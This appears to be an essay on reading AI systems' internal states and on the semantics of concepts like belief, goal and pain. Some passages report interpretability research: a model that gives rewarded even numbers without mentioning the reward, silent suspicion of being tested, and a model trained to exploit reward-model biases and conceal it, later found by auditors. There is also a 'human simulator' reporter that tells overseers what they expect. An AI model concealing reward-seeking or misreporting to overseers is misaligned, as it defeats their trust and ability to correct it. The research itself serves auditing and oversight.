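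Researchers tested whether a written description of a model's activity had identified a plan by changing the description and looking for effects on the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its activity at the end of that line suggested that it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese, used a second copy of the model to turn both versions into activity, and added the difference to the original model's activity. The model abandoned "rabbit" in about half of the attempts, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the plan in the description had some influence on the poem, but the method is far from precise.

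In another experiment, a line of code in the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activity did. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is more impressive than the mouse result because the edit contained no odd numbers for the model to repeat.

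So far, researchers have mainly used the method to find out whether models suspect they are being tested. The team applied it to 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as suspicious if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary programming sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of suspicious responses was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. The team couldn't check these results against the model's true credence that it was being tested, so they changed things that should affect it. Rewriting test questions to sound more natural lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 tests they tried. Artificially strengthening the model's representation of being in a test raised the rate.

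This is evidence that the descriptions track something like a belief, since the rate responds to evidence as the belief should. But the rate doesn't give the credence that a thought log would need. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to a test, and reading 100 tokens instead of 50 could have raised the rate but not lowered it.

### Looking for goals

Goals are harder to find than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about an Othello board by using the actual board state as labels, but they have no similar source of labels for goals. Chalmers found no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about the system's goals. One solution is to train a goal into a model and see whether someone else can find it.

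Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained in this way. The model had read invented documents describing 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to discover the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Without seeing any of the training data, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity succeeded, while agents with sparse autoencoders did not do so reliably. Typically, a successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

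The copy that wrote the descriptions started out as the same model, so it had read the same invented documents. It could have recognised chocolate in the activity and supplied the rest from memory, which makes the descriptions harder to interpret. They also depended on which layer the team used. Pairs trained on activity from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, but pairs trained on a later layer mentioned only particular biases. The Jacobian lens, which doesn't involve a second model, gives some independent support. It displayed "reward" and "bias" in a model with this kind of training, and "secretly" and "trick" in another that was disposed to write malicious code.

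Single neurons can also help. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared models' neurons before and after training that gave the models hidden behaviours, and the comparison helped an auditor find those behaviours. However, finding what a model is disposed to do is easier than finding what it wants. Agents that read descriptions of the Haiku model's activity were better at connecting its quirks to a common cause, but they didn't find significantly more quirks.

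Even a correct description may not separate a goal from a belief. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, we could say that Opus 4.6 wanted the reward and believed that even numbers would earn it. We could also say that it wanted to do what its developers intended and believed that the line about rewards indicated their intention. On either interpretation, changing "reward" to "penalty" should make it give odd numbers. To distinguish these interpretations, we would have to put the model in a situation where the two goals require different actions, for example by giving it convincing evidence that the reward was a programming mistake.

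## Whether informal concepts need a semantics of their own

Suppose someone ran this experiment and Opus 4.6 kept giving even numbers after learning that the reward was a mistake. We would probably conclude that it had wanted the reward. But another person could accept every result and still deny that a language model wants anything. More measurements of the model wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about what counts as wanting. An interpretation map may start from something exact, such as the number x in the door device, but it ends in *informal concepts* like "belief", "goal" and "pain", which people apply competently without being able to define them exactly.

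### Water before chemistry

The argument for giving informal concepts a semantics of their own is that we need to know something about both sides of a translation to check it. If a dictionary translates a French word as "glurg", we can't check the entry, however good our French is, because "glurg" has no meaning. Similarly, we know everything about x in the door device, but if we knew nothing about what believing involves, we couldn't check the claim that x above 0 is a belief that the door is open.

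Jessica Taylor uses water to illustrate the problem. Before chemistry, people could find water, drink it and ask for it, but they couldn't have known whether it was H₂O or XYZ, and the formulas would have meant almost nothing to them. To identify water with H₂O, chemists had to think about both the familiar liquid and the theory of atoms, and judge how well a proposed link between them fitted. Reading the later definition back into earlier uses of the word overlooks this step. Taylor thinks that imagination and some other mental concepts are now where water was before it was identified with H₂O. If we talk only about things with physical definitions, we can't describe the search for a definition of imagination.

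The example also suggests that a semantics for an informal concept can be modest. Chemists could test whether water was H₂O because they agreed on which samples were water. They could take liquid from a river, split it, and collect hydrogen and oxygen. They needed samples and some ways of telling water from other liquids, but they didn't need a definition of water.

Some of Taylor's readers were not persuaded. One said that "water" had always referred to H₂O, even when nobody knew it, and many externalists would agree. This may be true, but the chemists could not look up what the word referred to, so they had to start from what people already called water.

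Another reader suggested that we can express the earlier ignorance in physical terms. If the H₂O theory is true, the bottle contains H₂O, and if the XYZ theory is true, it contains XYZ. "The bottle contains water" is a shorter way of saying both. Taylor replied that we still have to explain what either theory would be true of, and the answer is water. But the suggestion shows that an undefined word can carry definite information, since on either theory the bottle doesn't contain wine. Others complained that her argument was about reference and not about the world. Taylor responded in *The absurdity of un-referenceable entities*, but their complaint matters less here because we are trying to explain reference.

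Belief and pain are harder to define scientifically than water because we can't isolate a sample of either, and because research might find that one word covers several things, as mineralogists found that "jade" covers two different minerals. Armstrong points out that even "human being" is very hard to define in physics, and that any such definition would be debatable. People who use the concept don't rely on physics, and translating it requires only a rough understanding. A rough understanding is usually enough for humans, but it may not be enough for a neural network or a crab, because our rough understandings differ in these cases.

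### Eliminating beliefs

We could avoid the problem by giving up the concepts. In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that belief and desire belong to a folk theory that has hardly improved since ancient Greece and explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or memory. He and Patricia Churchland expected neuroscience to replace this theory rather than find beliefs in the brain.

A common objection to the claim that there are no beliefs is that anyone who makes it must believe it. Churchland's reply, which seems fair, was that this assumes the theory he was rejecting. A defender of vital spirit, the substance once thought to make things alive, could argue in the same way that anyone who denies its existence must be dead.

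A better objection is that eliminating a concept doesn't remove the need for a semantics. We can say that there are no vampires because we know roughly what a vampire would be. "Vampire" and "werewolf" also differ in meaning, although neither refers to anything. Likewise, a neuroscientist who reports that brains contain no beliefs must have some idea of what would have counted as one. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had such an idea, and their critics mostly disputed it rather than the facts about the network.

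Eliminating informal concepts would also deprive us of explanations that are useful in practice. Chalmers accepts that we could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm. But such an explanation might be too complicated for us to follow, and it would leave out why the system acted and what different systems have in common. For example, two door devices, one made of silicon and the other of water pipes, might have no parts in common, but informal concepts let us describe both as shutting the door because they take it to be open.

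### Engineering a replacement

*Conceptual engineering* is the deliberate design of better concepts to replace or refine old ones. Chalmers's generalised propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat can have, are an example. He also mentions "belief*", a version of belief that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel designed to avoid questions about consciousness. Chalmers thinks each of our ordinary terms has several notions close to it. For "belief", he calls these belief1, belief2 and so on, and he thinks disputes about which of them is really belief are at least partly verbal.

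We could define such a series for the door device:

- A system has belief1 that the door is open if one of its states meets the information and use conditions for that content.
- It has belief2 if the state also supports many of the inferences that people draw from the door's being open, for example that there may be a draught.
- It has belief3 if it also has conscious thoughts about the door.

The device has belief1 but not belief2, and few people would attribute belief3 to it. The only remaining disagreement may be over who gets to use the word "belief".

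The usual objection to replacing an informal concept with a new one is that this changes the subject. The new concept can answer the original question only if it preserves whatever made people ask it. For example, someone who asks whether a program wants to be left running may be wondering whether switching it off would wrong it. Saying that the program has a generalised goal of continuing to run tells them something useful about what it will do, but a thermostat also has goals in that sense, so they still don't know whether switching the program off would wrong it.

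The old concept also guides the choice of a new one. Chalmers thinks the principle linking desires to beliefs and actions is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. A replacement for "desire" that ignored this principle would be hard to recognise as one. But identifying which principles are essential to an informal concept is already part of giving it a semantics. Engineering a new concept therefore works best after we have done some of that analysis, and it is most successful where we only want prediction.

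### Reference as communication

One of Taylor's readers, drawing on Quine and the philosopher Paul Grice, proposed that reference is a special case of communication. On this view, I say something because I expect you to work out why I said it. If I look at the door and say "Shut it", I am relying on you to realise that I don't mean the window. We should therefore ask what the speaker is trying to draw an imagined listener's attention to, rather than what a word refers to. Words have no "aboutness" of their own, so the question of how they really connect to things rests on a false assumption.

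This explains how people could use the word "water" before chemistry. A thirsty person who asked for it could rely on others to bring the right liquid. It also makes "gavagai" less puzzling, because the speaker has communicated successfully if listeners respond the same way whether they think of rabbits or attached rabbit parts.

Taylor doubted the proposal changed much, because what counts as useful communication also depends on the speaker's situation and on words without physical definitions. The reader answered that it was about reference and did not replace truth with usefulness.

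A more serious difficulty is that the account relies on people who expect things, intend things and have models of each other. Those are the states whose content we wanted to explain. In terms of Block's distinction, the account may explain how words inherit meaning from thoughts, but not how thoughts have meaning in the first place. It also doesn't help with a crab that may be in pain but isn't trying to communicate. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* separates the task of describing the mental content that a sentence picks out from the task of finding out when two minds can agree on that content. The earlier results about shared latent variables do the second for some concepts.

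### The cat that lost a leg

Ulf Hlobil and Robert Brandom (2024) start from inferences instead of reference. Topos Institute's *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously* (2024) explains their approach. The inference from "California is west of New York" to "New York is east of California" is good because of what "west" and "east" mean, although no rule of logic covers it. Similarly, "It's a cat" is a good reason for "It has four legs". They count premises as a good reason for a conclusion if it would be incoherent to accept the premises and reject the conclusion.

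If we add the premise "It lost a leg" to "It's a cat", we no longer have a good reason to conclude "It has four legs". Classical logic doesn't allow this because it is *monotonic*, meaning that adding premises never takes a conclusion away. We might say that the original premise was really "It's a cat that hasn't lost a leg", but then we would also have to exclude cats born with three legs, cats with an extra leg, and so on without end.

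Allowing for such exceptions takes more than dropping monotonicity, because other reasonable-looking rules bring it back. Consider three:

- *Containment*: premises are a good reason for anything that is already among them.
- *Conditionals*: some premises together with A are a good reason for B exactly when the premises without A are a good reason for "if A, then B".
- *Transitivity*: if some premises are a good reason for A, and the same premises together with A are a good reason for B, then the premises alone are a good reason for B.

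From these rules we can derive an absurd result about the cat:

1. By containment, "It's a cat", "It has four legs" and "It lost a leg" are together a good reason for "It has four legs".
2. By the rule for conditionals, "It's a cat" and "It has four legs" are a good reason for "If it lost a leg, it has four legs".
3. "It's a cat" is a good reason for "It has four legs", so by transitivity it is also a good reason for "If it lost a leg, it has four legs".
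4. By the rule for conditionals again, "It's a cat" and "It lost a leg" are a good reason for "It has four legs".

Hlobil and Brandom therefore don't assume transitivity. They start from the good inferences and treat logic as a vocabulary for talking about them. Once we know which inferences about cats and legs are good, the rule for conditionals determines whether each inference containing "If it's a cat, it has four legs" is good. We can then state this conditional, argue about it and perhaps give it up.

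Mental concepts seem to work the same way. "It believes that the door is open" and "It wants the door shut" together give us good reason to infer "It will push the door", but not if we add "Its motor is broken". Lewis's platitudes about persons have exceptions like this too. A list of good inferences, including their exceptions, would give us a standard for checking an interpretation map, because a state we interpret as a belief should affect the system in the ways the inferences lead us to expect. A state could also meet this standard to a greater or lesser degree. The door device supports the inference about pushing, but hardly any of the others we make about a person who believes a door is open.

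Such a list would be enormous. With two sentences, there are 16 ways to choose a set of premises and a set of conclusions. Seven of these are good inferences by containment, because some sentence is in both sets, and in one both sets are empty. That leaves eight to decide. With 20 sentences, there are about 3.5 billion to decide. People can't have learned these one at a time, so they must have some general way of telling which inferences are good, and we would still like to know what it is.

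Ciecierski and Grabarczyk point out that inferential theories, like conceptual-role theories, face the problem of holism. Hlobil and Brandom can reply that they count the inferences that are good, not the ones a particular person makes. But whether an inference is good depends on the context, such as a theology seminar or a chemistry laboratory, and people disagree about which inferences are good, particularly about what follows from "It is a machine".

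Inferences between sentences also don't always determine what words refer to. Before chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth would have accepted all the same inferences about "water", yet they were talking about different liquids. To determine what our words refer to, an inferential semantics needs some connection with perception and action. Without that connection, it can still identify which states behave like beliefs, but not what all of those beliefs are about.

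### Asking a simulated person

We might instead let the judgment of someone with more time to think settle the hard cases. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed something like this for human values, to give an AI system a goal that nobody can yet write down. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea that the utility of a possible world is how good I would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection.

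Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, made this precise. His proposal combines a mathematical description of a particular person's brain with a description of an imaginary environment that contains a computer with unlimited power. The person can think there for as long as they like, create companions and run simulations. Eventually the process outputs a number, and the AI system's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The system doesn't have to run the process, only reason about what it would output. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is an exact definition even though n would be extremely hard to calculate. Christiano thought his proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an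 adequate solution to controlling AI.

We can adapt the proposal to define an informal concept such as pain. A state would count as pain if and only if the simulated person, given a complete description of the state and its surroundings, would eventually output 1 instead of 0. This simulation is of the interpreter, whereas the earlier ones were meant to reproduce the processing we want to interpret. It seems to give "pain" an exact meaning without anyone having to write a definition.

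But it is not obvious why 1 should mean "yes, this is pain". Inside the simulation, it has this meaning because the person understood the question and intended to answer yes. From outside, 1 is only an output, like a push from the door device. If the person thought the question was about tissue damage, the same output would mean something else. To rule this out, we have to interpret the simulated person's thoughts, which is the problem we started with.

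If we decide that "pain" means whatever gets a 1, the output needs no interpretation, but the person giving the verdict can't be wrong. In the discussion of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's own short summary of the proposal, one reader imagined being locked in a box for life to answer a moral question, and thought that a person might give the wrong answer out of spite. Under this definition that answer would be correct, and a headache wouldn't count as pain if the person spitefully withheld the 1.

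Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating a very pleasant environment and a community to work with. But he also said that if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation, he would change his views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter morally. Similarly, a judge who discovered that they were a simulation might become much more willing to accept that programs can suffer. A definition of pain shouldn't depend on whether the judge finds this out.

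The verdict also depends on how we build the judge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether the model of the brain should include hunger. Hunger makes people think less clearly and less generously, but being able to suffer from it may be part of why we sympathise with others. Every such choice could affect the verdict after centuries of reflection. Even picking out the right person is difficult. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe, which would not single out that person.

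Even if the verdict is fixed, it may not be available when we need it. Another reader of Christiano's summary asked how an AI system could use such a definition early on, when it might not be able to predict the simulated person. It could ask us what counts as torture, but we don't know how to formalise that either.

A verdict can define some concepts well. Perhaps being funny is just being disposed to amuse people with a certain sense of humour. Pain seems different, because an animal in pain is already in pain before anyone considers the question. Ideal reflection would be excellent evidence about whether a state is pain, but that doesn't mean pain consists in the verdict.

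### Translators and human simulators

A similar distinction matters in practice in research on *eliciting latent knowledge*, getting an AI system to tell us what it knows. In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show, and we train a second program, the *reporter*, to answer questions by reading the system's internal state. We can train the reporter only on cases where we know the right answer.

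Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A *direct translator* translates what the system represents about the diamond into our words. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers as long as the camera shows what is there. Suppose a thief then takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. If the system has represented the theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe, because that is what we would think.

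Defining a concept by human verdicts can make the human simulator right by definition. If "the diamond is safe" meant only that a person watching the video would conclude that it was safe, the reporter's answer would have been correct. Christiano's judge is much better informed and might notice the theft, given access to the system's complete internal state. But the judge would have to work out what that state represents, and so would itself need to be a direct translator.

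The diamond is a relatively easy case, since we know what it means for a diamond to be missing. Suppose we asked the reporter whether the guard dog was in pain. A direct translator could answer only if the system represented something that corresponds to pain. If the system represented the dog's nerve signals and movements in great detail but had no category that matched our concept, someone would have to decide how "pain" applies to what the system represents. The human simulator could still answer, because people have opinions about whether a dog is in pain, and this could make it look like the better reporter.

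### Contents we have no concepts for

An AI system might also have concepts that we lack. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system analyses medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic, and identifies a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or something that doesn't fit our categories of disease, violence or weather. In a more extreme example, a system that makes maps keeps improving its methods until people can't recognise the results as maps.

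Cappelen and Dever think we can't always translate, although followers of Quine and Davidson might reply that radical interpretation always produces some result. We might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Radical interpretation also starts from beliefs, desires or rational action, and a system might have contents without having any of these.

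Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of coping with alien contents. One is *bridging*, where we find a content of ours that is suitably related to the alien one. For example, on one view "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything that could be true or false. We can't translate it exactly into a statement, but "I am in pain" is close enough for most purposes. The other is *integration*, where we learn the new concept ourselves. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", for the factor that the system discovered. If "gloobish" just means "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes", we have gained very little, because we could already say that. We want "gloobish" to refer to the factor itself, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew the formula. Cappelen and Dever warn that this depends on what gives the system's states their content, which may be very different from what gives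 our states theirs.

Chalmers also allows for thoughts we can't express. He suggests that a thought log may need new notation for them, and that even the new notation might capture them imperfectly.

If alien contents are possible, we need some limit on what counts as content. Otherwise someone could claim that the quartz crystals in a pet rock give it the content that it is snowing, under a metasemantics that applies only to rocks. Cappelen and Dever compare this with a recession. Creatures without banks or jobs could still have a recession if, for instance, they bartered much less than usual. But it wouldn't be a recession if they all needed haircuts, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. To rule out the rock, we have to know something similar about content, such as its role in explaining and assessing what a system does. "Content" is itself an informal concept, and we need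 some semantics for that concept to recognise an unfamiliar kind of content.

They apply this to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human being. An AI system without our concept of harm couldn't follow the rule as we understand it. But we could look among the system's own concepts for one whose content depends on facts about how well human lives go, and state the rule using that concept.

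### What an animal, an organoid or a program might feel

Disagreements about informal concepts matter most when we ask which systems can suffer. In 1980 David Lewis imagined a madman and a Martian, and wanted a theory on which both could be in pain. The madman is in the same brain state as other people in pain, but moderate exercise on an empty stomach causes it, and it makes him think about mathematics. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but it consists of fluid filling small cavities in his feet.

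Hermit crabs are a little like the Martian. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to abandon a type of shell they liked less, which suggests that they were weighing the shock against the value of the shell. A *brain organoid*, a small lump of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, would be a little like the madman if it produced the same pattern of activity as the corresponding tissue in a person with a burnt hand, because it has no hand to pull away.

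| System | Does the state have the usual causes and effects of pain? | Is it the same brain state as human pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis's madman | No | Yes |
| Lewis's Martian | Yes | No |
| Hermit crab that weighs a shock against a good shell | Some of them | No |
| Organoid with the activity pattern described above | No | In part |
| Program that avoids damage and learns from it | Some of them | No |

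Lewis proposed that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in creatures of its kind. The madman then counts as being in pain because his state usually plays that role in humans, and the Martian because his state usually plays it in Martians. This resembles Lewis's view about the calculator with a faulty register. But the proposal gives no clear answer for the organoid, because the physical facts are compatible with two answers. The organoid might be in pain if we classify it with the humans whose cells it came from, but not if we classify it with other organoids, since nothing plays the role of pain in them.

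Desire has the same problem. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected a dish of living neurons to the video game Pong. Electrical signals conveyed the ball's position to the cells, the cells' activity moved the paddle, and their rallies became longer with practice. We could say that the dish had the goal of hitting the ball in Chalmers's generalised sense. Whether it wanted to hit the ball in a richer sense depends on what else wanting requires. Kagan and colleagues called the cells sentient, by which they meant that the cells responded to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Other scientists objected to the word because many readers would take it to mean that the cells had feelings, though the two groups could have agreed about everything that happened in the dish.

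For most people, the important thing about pain is that it hurts, but the table has no column for how a state feels. The International Association for the Study of Pain also defines pain as an unpleasant experience, linked to tissue damage or resembling one that is. This definition is useful for doctors because their patients can usually describe their experiences, but it doesn't tell us which physical states are unpleasant to be in.

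This is why Chalmers thinks that logging a system's conscious states would be harder than logging its thoughts. We can define a generalised belief or goal by its causes and effects, so all the physical and computational facts together may be enough to determine which ones a system has. He thinks there is a much wider gap between those facts and facts about consciousness. Interpretation may not be enough there, and we may also need a scientific theory of which states give rise to experience. A thought log could therefore record pain, defined by its causes and effects, long before anyone knew whether the system consciously felt it.
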